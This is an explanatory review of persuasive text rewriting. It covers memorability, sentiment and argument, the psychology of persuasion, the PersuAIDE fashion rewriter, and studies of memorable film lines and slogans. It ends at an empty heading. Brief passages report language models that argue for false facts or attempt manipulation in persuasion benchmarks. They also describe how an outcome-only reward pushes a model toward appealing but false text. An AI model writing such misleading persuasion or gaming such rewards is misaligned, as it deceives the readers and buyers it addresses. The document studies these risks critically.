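# Persuasive rewriting of text: memorability, sentiment, argument and the risk to accuracy

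## What persuasive rewriting is, and the three properties

Persuasive rewriting means changing the wording of a text so that readers are more likely to remember, like or believe it. Advertisers, speechwriters and editors have long done this by hand. A rewriting system is a program that takes a source text and returns a new version meant to serve a stated aim, such as selling a dress or getting patients to keep an appointment.

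According to *Echoes of Persuasion* (Guerini, Özbal and Strapparava, 2015), most definitions of persuasion involve changing the receiver's mental state through communication, possibly to prompt an action. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adds that the effort must be intentional. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly engages the other person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by inducing false beliefs. A looser definition suits rewriting better: persuasion is changing what a reader believes, feels or does through a message. This definition leaves out intention because it is hard to establish what a program intends, and a message can change readers' minds whether or not anyone intended it to.

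*Let me convince you to buy my product* (Munigala, Tamilselvam and Sankaran, 2017) describes an early system that rewrote fashion descriptions by substituting and adding single words. Newer systems mostly use language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as pairs of dull and lively product descriptions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

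### Memorability, sentiment and argumentation

Three properties of a text matter most for what follows, and each goes with a different response in the reader.

Memorability is how well readers retain a text. Researchers measure it either by how often people repeat a line or list it as worth remembering (quotability) or by how reliably people can tell that they have seen a text before (recognition memory). Recognition is easier than recall, in which people have to reproduce the words unaided. Guerini and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people recalled and recognised brand names beginning with a plosive, a sound such as "p", "t" or "k", more often than other brand names. *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between memorability and long, winding text.

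Sentiment, also called valence, is how positive or negative the wording is. Changing it is meant to affect how much readers like a text or product, which researchers measure by asking for ratings on a scale or counting clicks and purchases. Clicks are easy to collect, but people also click out of curiosity or by mistake, so a click count is a proxy, or indirect measure, of liking. A program can also score a text's sentiment by counting positive words, but adding words like "dazzling" raises that score whether or not readers like the result.

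Argumentation is giving reasons and evidence for a claim and connecting them to it. Its target is belief, and researchers usually measure its effect by the change in what people say they believe. In the simplest design, they ask the same question before and after the message and subtract the first answer from the second. Some researchers then divide the change by the room left on the scale, since a reader who starts at 6 out of 7 can only move up by one point. Others skip the first question and compare readers of the message with a control group that never saw it.

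Researchers also study other responses. Guerini and colleagues used sentences that drew applause in political speeches and tweets that people shared, and other researchers count donations. The evidence suggests that these measures do not all track one underlying quantity. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen language models. In the test closest to this report's subject, each model rewrote 230 human-written texts to make them more persuasive, and a smaller program, trained on human judgements of such pairs, scored the results. Other tests had the model argue for a debatable opinion, or try to persuade a simulated person to donate money or believe a false claim.

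The tests ranked the models quite differently. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Across the eight tests with stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of the disagreement came from refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and among the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation, where it often declined the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but when told to argue for a false fact, it corrected the fact in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false fact, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. A persuasion score therefore depends on both how well a model persuades and how often it does the task as told, and it is informative mainly about the task that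 produced it.

The list of three properties is a choice. Munigala and colleagues aimed at memorability and sentiment and named argumentation as future work, and their scheme is handy because each item points to a response that someone can measure. Other authors cut the subject up differently. Duerr and Gloor (2021), in *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 77 articles and sorted what they found into five categories:

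- benevolence, or showing readers what they stand to gain (8 features, among them scarcity and social proof);
- linguistic appropriacy, or fitting the language to the reader (14 features);
- logical argumentation (12 features);
- trustworthiness (15 features);
- tools and datasets, which is a list of resources for builders and describes no property of a text.

The two schemes partly overlap. Positive wording appears under trustworthiness, as "valence" and "emotionality", but none of the 49 features covers memorability. Logical argumentation includes reminding people of favours they owe, which may well persuade them but gives no reason to believe a claim is true. A rewriter that worked only on memorability, sentiment and argumentation would miss politeness, appeals to authority, and most of what makes a message suit one reader and annoy another. Duerr and Gloor stress that no single feature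 is enough.

### Why simple cues can persuade

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model offers an account of how a rhyme or a warm adjective could persuade readers without giving them a reason to believe anything. It describes two routes to a changed attitude, which differ in how much effort readers put in. On the central route, people think through the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on a cue, meaning something they can notice and use without weighing the arguments, such as the speaker's credentials. Shelly Chaiken drew much the same distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) write that careful thinking requires both motivation and ability, which includes having enough knowledge and time. People who lack either motivation or ability can still rely on cues. Research on language models still uses Petty and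 Cacioppo's model, for instance in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea on 80 students at the University of Toronto. They read a speech by a university administrator who wanted to switch from two terms a year to three. Some students were told that the change could come in 1981, others that it could come only in 1985, when it would matter less to them. Some read a speech with one argument by a likable administrator, who had praised the students and the city. The rest read a speech with five arguments by an unlikable administrator, who had insulted both. Chaiken compared each group's opinion with a control group's on a 15-point scale. Among students with little at stake, the likable speaker with one argument moved opinion by 4.68 points and the unlikable speaker with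 five moved it by 2.18. Among students with more at stake, the likable speaker moved opinion by 2.78 points and the unlikable speaker by 3.73, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

So the result is firmer for inattentive readers than for attentive ones. An earlier experiment in the same paper varied the speaker's likability and the number of arguments separately, with 183 students in the analysis. The differences within each group were in the predicted direction, but the test of whether stakes changed the effect of either factor was not statistically significant. About ten days later, opinion change among low-stakes students who had read the likable speaker had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65, while that of high-stakes students had held roughly steady.

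Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, objected that there is only one process. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, because "an expert favours it" supports a conclusion for readers who believe experts are usually right, just as a fact about the proposal supports it through some other belief. They say the cues and arguments in the classic experiments differed in difficulty. In the best known of these, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), readers responded more to the source's expertise when they had little at stake, and more to the quality of the arguments when they had much at stake. But the note about expertise was short and came first, while the arguments were long and came afterwards. Kruglanski and Thompson looked through thirteen prominent experiments and judged the cue easier to take in every time.

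They then made the cue harder to process by giving students a full-page résumé of a man who supported compulsory final exams. The résumé presented him as either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for young children. On a scale from −4 to 4, students whom the exams might affect rated the policy at 0.22 when the curriculum expert backed it and −0.95 when the physical education specialist did. Expertise made no reliable difference to students whom the exams would not affect, so the classic pattern was reversed. In a further experiment, some students had to remember a nine-digit number while reading. This weakened the effect of expertise when the résumé was a page long, but not when it was two sentences long.

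The objection is a good one, but it changes the explanation more than the forecast for rewriting. Slogans and adjectives are short, easy to read and often placed first, so both accounts predict that they will reach a reader who is making little effort. The size of the effects should temper that forecast. A related prediction is that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the strength of arguments than other people do. In a replication project with 2,365 participants, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but this extra sensitivity was not reliable. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the outcome as mixed. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) tested an improved procedure on 1,219 people in nine places and found the extra sensitivity, but it explained only about 2% of the variation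 in attitudes. Chaiken's cues also concerned who was speaking, so experiments on wording are needed to show whether the wording of a sentence works in the same way.

### Accuracy, honesty and a worked example

A text is accurate if its claims match the facts. An honest writer avoids saying what they believe is false, and also avoids creating a false impression by selection or emphasis. Someone who copies a wrong figure in good faith is honest, even though the figure is inaccurate. A writer can also be dishonest while making only accurate claims, for example by correctly reporting the good results of a trial and leaving out the rest.

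A large part of persuasive writing is choosing which facts to emphasize. Munigala and colleagues compare it to caricature, because the seller amplifies a few facts that suit the customer while "inhibiting (or down-playing)" the others. People who rewrite by hand do the same, and they do not always see it as a matter of honesty. In *What Makes a Message Persuasive?*, Duerr, Lange and Gloor (2021) watched nine people make short emails more persuasive, including a loan application. One participant, who worked in education policy, would not invent facts but was willing to play them down. This person wanted to mention extra securities for the loan but held back because that was factual information, yet drew attention away from the applicant's sick daughter.

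Meaning preservation, the third property alongside accuracy and honesty, is the degree to which a rewrite makes the same claims as its source, with the same strength and limits. It depends only on how the two texts compare, so a faithful rewrite of a mistaken source will also be mistaken.

The following example is invented. Suppose the source text reads:

> In a six-week trial of 200 adults, the lamp shortened the time taken to fall asleep by 9 minutes on average; one in ten reported headaches.

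The table gives one rewrite for each property, in the style of ordinary advertising.

| Aim | Rewrite | Drops | Adds | Exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorability | "Nod off nine minutes sooner." | The trial, the words "on average", the headaches | Nothing | An average becomes a promise to every buyer |
| Sentiment | "In a six-week trial of 200 adults, this wonderful lamp eased people to sleep a full 9 minutes sooner on average; just one in ten reported mild headaches." | Nothing | "Wonderful", and "mild", for which the source gives no basis | "A full" enlarges the benefit and "just" shrinks the harm |
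| Argumentation | "Buy the lamp, because it works. In a six-week trial of 200 adults it shortened the time taken to fall asleep by 9 minutes on average, so you will wake up better rested." | The headaches | Better rest on waking, which the source does not mention | "It works" and "you will" turn an average into a certainty |

"Wonderful" is an opinion, and most readers will discount it in an advertisement. "Mild" is a claim about how bad the headaches were, though it looks like another opinion. It is a fabrication, meaning a factual claim that neither the source text nor any other available evidence supports. The last clause of the argued version also contains a fabrication, presented as a conclusion.

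The aims themselves don't require any of this. An argued version could read "If lying awake bothers you more than a headache would, the lamp may be worth a try", followed by the source sentence in full. This version gives a reason, leaves the decision to the reader and omits nothing from the source, but it is longer and less exciting.

Suppose a rewrite cuts the source sentence off at the semicolon: "In a six-week trial of 200 adults, the lamp shortened the time taken to fall asleep by 9 minutes on average." Every word is still true, but a reader deciding whether to buy the lamp will come away with a false picture, because people who read a trial result that mentions no side effects tend to assume there were none worth mentioning. Some omissions don't mislead. Leaving out "six-week", for example, would not change most buyers' decisions. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change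 what the reader concludes or does, and that depends on the reader and the purpose as well as the text.

The source sentence itself does not mention a comparison group, so some of the headaches, and some of the 9 minutes, might have occurred without any lamp. A rewriting system given only this sentence cannot supply the missing information.

### Two ways to balance appeal against accuracy

A system that produces several candidate rewrites needs a rule for choosing among them. One common rule is a weighted sum. If *w* is the share of the weight on appeal, then

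score = *w* × appeal + (1 − *w*) × accuracy.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catchy but false version ("Asleep in nine minutes flat") scores 0.9 for appeal and 0.4 for accuracy, and that a full version with the headaches in it scores 0.6 and 1.0. With equal weights the full version wins:

- catchy version: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65
- full version: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.80

With 80% of the weight on appeal, the false version wins:

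- catchy version: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- full version: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.68

The two scores are equal when 0.4 + 0.5*w* = 1.0 − 0.4*w*, which gives *w* = 2/3. Above that value the system gives buyers the false version, though nothing about the lamp or the trial makes two-thirds special. A weighted sum always sets a rate at which appeal can make up for lost accuracy. At *w* = 0.8, a gain of 0.15 in appeal offsets a loss of 0.6 in accuracy. At *w* = 1, accuracy counts for nothing. This is what happens with an outcome reward, a training signal that scores only the text's effect on the audience and ignores how the text achieved it. Under reinforcement learning with such a signal, the false version earns 0.9 and the full one 0.6, so the model drifts towards writing more text like the false version.

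The alternative is to set a minimum accuracy. The system first discards every candidate with an accuracy below, say, 0.95, then picks the most appealing of the rest. It discards the false version, which scores 0.4, regardless of the weights or how appealing that version is. If no candidate passes, the system can return the source text unchanged.

A minimum accuracy score is only as useful as the way accuracy is measured, though. If the score only checks whether each statement is true, the version that stops at the semicolon gets 1.0. If that version also scores 0.8 for appeal because it doesn't mention headaches, it passes the minimum and beats the full version, which scores 0.6, as the most appealing candidate left. To exclude it, the system needs a second requirement that compares the rewrite with the source and checks whether any fact that matters to the reader's decision is missing.

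## A fashion rewriter built on catchy lines and adjectives

Munigala and colleagues at IBM Research in India built PersuAIDE, a fashion rewriter, and presented it at a 2017 workshop on machine learning and creativity. They had noticed that a search for a blue evening gown returned results such as "Blue Off Shoulder Mini Skater Dress", which were relevant but didn't make shoppers want to buy. They wanted descriptions that promised a "magical attraction" at a party.

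The program uses one step to make the text memorable, by borrowing from a well-known line, and another to make its sentiment more positive, by adding flattering adjectives. It never compares its output with the source text, so it lacks the check for missing facts that was needed in the lamp example.

### How the program rewrites a sentence

The program first needs a record of which words go together in fashion writing. Munigala and colleagues collected about 425,000 sentences from the fashion site Chictopia and Vogue's Indian site, and added slogans, clichés, film lines and quotations. They ran all of this through a parser, a program that links the words of each sentence in grammatical pairs called dependency relations. In "she wore a red dress", for example, "dress" depends on "wore" as its object, and "red" depends on "dress" as its modifier. Counting them gave a table of 51,000 words and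 4.6 million relations.

Given a product description, the program then works in four steps:

1. It finds the most similar slogan, quotation or film line in its collection, using a neural network that compares the meanings of two sentences.
2. It picks out the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in both sentences. It also looks up related forms in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links English words, so that an adjective in one sentence can supply a verb for the other.
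3. It swaps a word in one sentence for a word of the same part of speech from the other, choosing the swap with the highest matching score.
4. It puts positive adjectives such as "dazzling" or "wonderful" in front of nouns. The authors picked the list by hand, and the choice depends on whether the noun is a colour, a garment or a piece of jewellery.

The swap can move words from the famous line into the product description, or from the description into the line.

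### The matching score

The score estimates how well a new word would fit the grammatical links of the word it replaces. Suppose the old word takes part in *n* relations. The program puts the candidate in its place and looks up how often each of the resulting pairs occurred in the collection. If those frequencies are *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, then

score = exp[(log *f*₁ + log *f*₂ + … + log *f*ₙ) / *n*].

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this equals the *n*th root of *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ, which is the geometric mean. For two relations with frequencies of 100 and 4, the score is √400 = 20, whereas the ordinary average would be 52. The geometric mean penalises a word that occurs often with one neighbour but rarely with another. A word with frequencies of 30 and 30 would score higher, at 30, although its pairs occurred only 60 times in total against 104. A single pair that never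 occurred would make the score zero, and Munigala and colleagues do not explain whether they corrected for that.

The formula favours combinations that fashion writers already use often. This helps with grammar but works against memorability, since memorable lines tend to use unusual words. An earlier slogan generator, *BRAINSUP* (Özbal, Pighin and Strapparava, 2013), used a similar measure of word relations but added a separate reward for rare words, which users could turn up or down.

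A sentence made of common word pairs can still be nonsense. For a cigarette slogan, BRAINSUP once produced "Unscrupulous doctors smoke armored units", in which "unscrupulous doctors" and "armored units" are both ordinary phrases. PersuAIDE's score has the same weakness, and it doesn't measure whether the new sentence is true of the product.

### What happened to the product facts

In both worked examples in the paper's table of results, the labels for the product description and the quotation appear to be swapped. "Think pink but don't wear it" is labelled "Fashion Description", and "Comes with a matching slip" is labelled "Matching Quotation". But AnOther Magazine's *Pink in Fashion* attributes the pink line to the designer Karl Lagerfeld, and Out's *Karl Lagerfeld* (2013) prints a version in which he credits the first half to Diana Vreeland. Munigala and colleagues also give "pink" and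 "wear" as examples of words from the quotation. With the labels corrected, both examples show the program moving one word from the description into the quotation.

A slip is an undergarment worn beneath a dress, so the original description told buyers that they would get one in a matching colour or style. The program took "match" from it and produced "Think pink but don't match it". This line omits the slip, advises against matching, and adds a colour that the description never mentioned, so a shopper looking at a blue dress would read about pink. The adjective step then changed it to "Think gleaming pink but don't match it". It is also a weaker joke than Lagerfeld's, which depends on praising pink and then refusing to wear it.

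In the other example, the description suggests accentuating an outfit with a sling bag and a bracelet. The borrowed line says that jewelry may cost more than clothes but clothes matter more. The program replaced the first "clothes" with "outfit", giving the ungrammatical "more expensive than outfit", and later put "stylish" before the second "clothes". The final text omits the bag and the bracelet, and its claim that clothes are "more important than jewelry" undermines the original suggestion to wear a bracelet.

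Both rewrites fail to preserve meaning, and the memorability step caused nearly all of the loss. The sentiment step keeps its input sentence and adds words to it. In the paper's example, a "Blue Embroidered Net Semi-Stitched Anarkali Gown" (an Anarkali is a long, flared dress) gains the words "dazzling" and "gracious" and keeps every product detail. "Gleaming" is riskier than "dazzling" because it can describe how a fabric looks. The program chooses it without any information about whether the cloth shines, and it would be false for matt cotton.

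Two hand-picked examples cannot show how often PersuAIDE succeeds or goes wrong. Munigala and colleagues call the system a work in progress and report checking outputs by hand. They did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They also did not ask readers to rate the new descriptions, remember them or choose a product, so there is no evidence that PersuAIDE persuaded anyone.

A larger team, Munigala, Mishra and colleagues (2018), followed up a year later with *PersuAIDE ! An Adaptive Persuasive Text Generation System for Fashion Domain*. *Pragmatic evaluations of automated linguistic creativity* (Gatti, Stock and colleagues, 2021) reports that they evaluated the system with BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Such overlap is weak evidence of persuasion. *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion* reports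 a similar overlap score, ROUGE, and cautions that it shows the generated text to be relevant but "not necessarily persuasive".

### Earlier systems that borrowed familiar lines

The idea of borrowing a famous line has better support than PersuAIDE's outputs suggest. Gatti and colleagues explain it with the optimal innovation hypothesis, which Giora and colleagues put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that people most enjoy a small twist on something familiar, followed by the familiar thing itself, and enjoy complete novelty least. The twist only works on readers who recognise the original, so a shopper who has never heard Lagerfeld's line will miss the joke in the altered version and find its advice about pink strange.

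Programs had been making such twists for a decade. Strapparava, Valitutti and Stock (2007), in *Words not cast in stone*, varied familiar expressions for advertisers and took the emotional content of the result into account. BRAINSUP also let its users choose an emotion. Munigala and colleagues were therefore not the first to combine a catchy line with sentiment, although they wrote that almost all the earlier systems were designed only for memorability. Their use of product descriptions has a stronger claim to novelty, since these are much flatter than headlines.

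*Slogans Are Not Forever* (Gatti, Özbal and colleagues, 2015) presents a system that adapts well-known expressions to the day's news. Its headline version, Heady-Lines, extracts keywords from a news summary, finds a related proverb or title of a song, film or book, and changes or inserts one word. For a story about an executive who resigned after his arrest on fraud charges, it turned *Crime and Punishment* into "Fraud and punishment". The one-word limit keeps the original recognisable. Heady-Lines also discards candidates that are too ungrammatical or too distant from the story. Munigala and colleagues, by contrast, describe no minimum score below which PersuAIDE would leave a description unchanged.

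Gatti and colleagues tested Heady-Lines on readers with ten news stories. For each story, a person picked one of the three to seven headlines the program proposed. Raters judged eight of the ten creative and seven relevant. Other readers then saw headlines in pairs and chose the one that would make them want to read the article. The program's headlines came first for four of the ten stories against the better headlines by members of the public, who had three minutes to write one.

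Raters found none of the original headlines from the BBC and the New York Times creative, yet readers preferred them on the whole. They ranked 2.7 on average, ahead of Heady-Lines at 3.7, in contests with between seven and eight entries. The comparison covered only ten stories, which is too few to settle much.

The same researchers tested memory with Mockingbird, a program that changes words in the chorus of a well-known song to fit a news story and has a synthesiser sing it. Participants saw five news items, some with songs and some without. Six days later they tried to pick out the five headlines from a list of twenty. Among the 165 people whose answers counted, 64% recognised the headline paired with a fitted song, compared with 53% for a headline with no song, 52% for one with a randomly changed song, and 47% for one with an unchanged song. The differences across conditions were statistically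 significant, but the researchers report only an overall test, which does not show which conditions differ from each other.

That result supports placing a catchy line next to the facts. Mockingbird's listeners could also read the headline and a description of the story, so the song didn't have to convey the information. PersuAIDE, however, replaces the information with the catchy line.

*No Time Like the Present* (Alnajjar, Leppänen and Toivonen, 2019) describes a simpler way to keep the facts. Its program leaves an accurate headline intact and puts a known phrase in front of it, as in "To each his own: The Finns Party lose three seats in Jyväskylä". Ratings from online judges suggested that this made headlines more creative without making them less descriptive. Applied to a pink dress, the method might give "Think pink: comes with a matching slip", which still mentions the slip. But the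 added phrase can mislead, as when the program put the film title *Legends of the Fall* in front of a headline about a party winning the most seats.

### The planned argument and the caricature

Munigala and colleagues planned to add argumentation for lines that a reader might dispute. Their example turns "amplify the appeal with a wristwatch" into "How could you not amplify the appeal with a wristwatch??" This rhetorical question makes disagreement sound unreasonable without giving a reason to agree, so it is not argumentation.

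A real argument might be that a wristwatch suits this outfit because the short sleeves leave the wrist bare. The source sentence does not mention the sleeves, so a program given only that sentence would have to invent the reason. To make arguments rather than just swap words, a rewriter therefore needs facts about the product and a way to identify which of them support the claim.

The paper compares selling to caricature, with the seller playing down whatever is "not relevant to persuade the consumer". This is an early and unusually frank statement of the honesty problem. A fact that doesn't help persuade buyers can still matter a great deal to them. For example, "semi-stitched" in the gown's description means that a tailor still has to finish the garment. A seller might play that down, but a customer who needs the gown on Saturday would want to know it.

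The comparison also leaves out that caricature is harmless because viewers usually know the face and know that the artist has exaggerated. An online shopper has not seen the gown and has only the description and a few pictures to go on.

PersuAIDE did not carry out this plan, as it has no step for ranking facts by their appeal or choosing which ones to play down. It left out the matching slip because the borrowed line had no place for it. This omission hurts the seller as well as the buyer, since any seller would want to mention the slip.

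### From pipelines to prompts

Language models have since replaced this kind of pipeline. Anyone can now type a product description into a chatbot and ask for a catchier version, without a parser, a table of word pairs or a list of adjectives. These models write far more fluently, and their typical mistakes are different.

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2022) wrote *Can Pretrained Language Models Generate Persuasive, Faithful, and Informative Ad Text* partway through the change, when researchers still fine-tuned models for the job. They trained models on 180,000 product listings and tested them partly on saris, computers and mobile phones, which the training data did not include. One version saw only a picture of the product. On these unfamiliar products, raters found persuasive wording in 74% of its bullet points, compared with 51% of the sellers' own. Its faithfulness, meaning how far the picture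 and product data supported what it wrote, was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the sellers. It made up facts, whereas PersuAIDE had lost them. A version that read the product data instead scored 0.53 for faithfulness, but raters found persuasive wording in only 27% of its bullet points.

Fluency did not guarantee memorability either. In *Long-Term Ad Memorability* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, made weak advertisements more memorable and strong ones less so, according to a program trained to predict how well people remember them. A writer who turned every advertisement into a middling one would produce the same pattern. Today's models are much more capable, and a user can ask them for a catchier line that still mentions the slip, a request that PersuAIDE's formula could not express.

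## Film quotes and slogans: what makes a line memorable

*You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) compares famous film lines with forgotten ones that are alike in most other respects. Without that control, the comparison would reveal little about wording, because a line's fame depends partly on the actor, the scene and the popularity of the film.

The researchers took the scripts of about 1,000 films and looked up which lines users of IMDb, an online film database, had listed as memorable quotes. They paired each listed sentence with an unlisted one that had the same number of words, was spoken by the same character in the same film, and was as close as possible in the script. They matched length because short lines are probably easier to remember, and position because listed lines cluster near the start and especially the end of a film. This gave about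 2,200 pairs.

One pair of lines comes from *Jackie Brown*: "Half a million dollars will always be missed" and "I know the type, trust me on this." The paper leaves readers to guess which line IMDb users listed.

A listing on IMDb is a measure of quotability, and nobody tested whether people could remember the lines.

### Unusual words in ordinary sentences

To measure how unusual each line was, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built simple language models by counting words in American news text from the 1960s. In the simplest version, the probability of a line is the product of the probabilities of its words:

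P(line) = *p*(word 1) × *p*(word 2) × … × *p*(word *n*).

The lower the product, the more unusual the line. A word missing from the news text would make the product zero, so they added 0.2 to every count. Other versions used sequences of two and three words.

The listed line was more unusual in 61% of pairs when they counted single words, and in 59% and 60% when they counted sequences. When they replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, the listed line was more unusual in only 44% of pairs, and there was no reliable difference for sequences. So memorable lines tended to put uncommon words into ordinary sentence patterns, whereas PersuAIDE favoured common word pairs.

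Listed lines were also more general, meaning a listener needed less of the surrounding story to understand them. A line containing "she" makes sense only to someone who knows who she is. Among the pairs that differed in their use of third-person pronouns, the listed line had fewer in 64%. It also used "a" or "an" more often in 57%, and had fewer past-tense verbs in 58% and more present-tense verbs in 55%.

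These differences are modest, since guessing at random would give 50%. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, picked the listed line 64% of the time using 52 measures of unusualness, generality and similarity to slogans. When it used only the individual words in each line, its accuracy was 60%.

Six native English speakers did better, averaging 78% on 11 or 12 pairs each from films they had not seen, with individual scores from 58% to 100%. Their comments had suggested examining unusual phrasing and general themes. About 11,300 people later took the test online and averaged 72%, although they could have looked up the answers. Readers evidently notice something in quotable lines that those 52 measures missed.

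The matching cannot remove every other influence. An actor may have paused before the listed line, or the director may have cut to a close-up. The researchers also did not rewrite any lines, so the study shows which features are associated with quotability, but not whether adding them to a dull line would make people quote it.

### Do slogans resemble memorable film lines?

Of the texts in this research, slogans most resemble the output of a rewriting system, but they don't naturally come paired with forgettable lines. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore trained one language model on film lines listed as memorable and another on unlisted lines, then checked which model gave each of 431 advertising slogans the higher probability. If slogans share the wording of memorable lines, the first model should usually give the higher probability.

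The model won for 56% of slogans when it used single words, but with sequences of two and three words its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. With single parts of speech, it won for 73% of slogans, but also for 68% of the ordinary news sentences used for comparison. Sequences of parts of speech separate slogans from news sentences better. With pairs, the model won for 64% of slogans and 50% of news sentences.

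The generality measures show the same pattern. Past-tense verbs made up 15% of the present- and past-tense verbs in slogans, compared with 21% in listed film lines and 27% in unlisted ones. Slogans also used third-person pronouns about as rarely as the listed lines did. Slogans therefore resemble quotable lines more clearly in grammar than in vocabulary, which is unsurprising given their different subjects.

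### Rhyme, alliteration and plosives

Guerini and colleagues used the same film pairs to study sound, and added three more collections:

- 11,019 pairs of tweets in which the same person shared the same link, where one tweet got more retweets;
- 2,600 pairs of sentences from political speeches, where one came just before applause, laughter or another reaction;
- 1,533 slogans, each paired with a New York Times sentence of the same length and similar content.

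They looked up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and counted its phonemes, or separate sounds. The rhyme score is the number of repeated word endings divided by the total number of phonemes in the sentence. The alliteration score does the same for word beginnings. Both scores are crude because they ignore stress and syllables and count a repeated word as a repeated sound. "Different Stores, Different Stories" scores 0.62 for rhyme and 0.90 for alliteration, partly because "different" occurs twice.

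Some repetition happens by accident, so Guerini and colleagues also set a threshold for each score at the average for 534 tongue twisters. The table gives the share of sentences above that threshold, with the more successful text first in each pair of figures.

| Texts compared | Rhyme | Alliteration | Plosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans and news sentences | 5.5% and 0.5% | 4.3% and 0.3% | 41.0% and 46.0% |
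| Listed and unlisted film lines | 4.1% and 1.8% | 2.5% and 1.1% | 36.3% and 39.7% |
| More and less retweeted tweets | 1.2% and 0.6% | 0.8% and 0.3% | 36.4% and 38.5% |
| Speech sentences with and without a reaction | 3.3% and 2.5% | 2.3% and 1.2% | 41.5% and 36.2% |

Rhyme and alliteration were more common in the successful texts in every comparison. The gap is widest for slogans but least informative there, because it may show only that copywriters like rhyme and reporters avoid it. The film lines and tweets are better evidence, since the same character or person produced both texts in each pair. But 96 out of 100 quotable film lines fell below the tongue-twister threshold for rhyme, so a line can easily be quotable without it. Apart from its effect on memorability, rhyme may also make a claim seem truer.

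Plosives were associated with success only in political speeches. They were less common in slogans than in news sentences, and in more popular tweets than in less popular ones. They made no reliable difference in film lines. These results do not match what the earlier finding on brand names had suggested.

A more recent experiment gives another reason to doubt that plosives help. In *Phonemic composition influences words' aesthetic appeal and memorability* (Matzinger and Košić, 2025), 100 native English speakers memorised twelve invented words and then typed as many as they could. They recalled 53% of the words made from sounds that the linguist David Crystal had ranked as appealing, such as "sleemious", and 36% of those made from sounds he had ranked low, such as "gruhious". Three of the four words in the first group contain no plosive, while all four in the second contain at least one.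 Spelling may explain part of the gap, because "dwougious" is hard to type correctly even if you remember how it sounded. Recall did not follow the participants' own ratings of the words. They rated these two groups about equally appealing and preferred a middle group, of which they recalled 42%.

Guerini and colleagues also had a classifier choose the more successful text in each pair. Adding sound scores to information about the words raised its accuracy from 69% to 72% for film lines and from 83% to 88% for slogans, but made no reliable difference for speeches. When they trained it on the sounds of political speeches and tested it on film lines, it chose correctly only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, so the sounds that earn a speech applause evidently differ from those that get a film line onto IMDb.

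### Testing what people recognise

People may quote a line because it is funny or suits the occasion, so researchers have to test people's memory to find out what they remember. Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,500 sentences and 500 native English speakers in *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*. Their full paper appeared in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026.

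Every sentence had six words, so length could not explain differences in memorability. According to the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*, the sentences came from sources such as novels, news articles and film dialogue, and each participant saw about 1,000 of them, some of them repeated. Participants pressed a button when they thought they had seen a sentence before. A sentence's score is the share of correct responses to it, so it falls when people miss a repeat or "recognise" a sentence they hadn't seen.

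"Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98, close to perfect. "The weather was warm and dry" scored 0.79, and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56.

Two things predicted the scores about equally well in the 2025 analysis. One was the average memorability of the individual words, which an earlier experiment had measured. The other was how distinctive the sentence's meaning was. To measure distinctiveness, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two sentences, the cosine distance between them is

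1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A sentence's distinctiveness is its average distance from a large number of other sentences. Distinctiveness mattered more when the individual words were forgettable. "Olive oil" and "tanning" are not strange in themselves, but few people have seen them in the same question.

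Clark and colleagues explain this by proposing that memories are noisy. A reader stores an imperfect copy of a sentence's meaning, and if many other sentences mean nearly the same thing, the copy could have come from any of them. Consistent with this, people made more false alarms when a similar sentence, or one sharing an important word, had appeared earlier in the session. So a line's memorability depends partly on what other lines the reader has seen, and a slogan will stand out less once competitors have copied it.

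People are poor at predicting which sentences they will recognise. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) report in *To Words and Beyond* that people's guesses about the memorability of these sentences correlated only 0.24 with the measured scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone guessing this well would pick the more memorable of two random sentences about 58% of the time. The people who judged film lines chose correctly 72% to 78% of the time. The comparison is rough, because each film pair contained one line that fans had singled out and one that they had not, but it suggests that people are much better at judging quotability than at predicting what they will recognise.

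### Language models as judges of memorability

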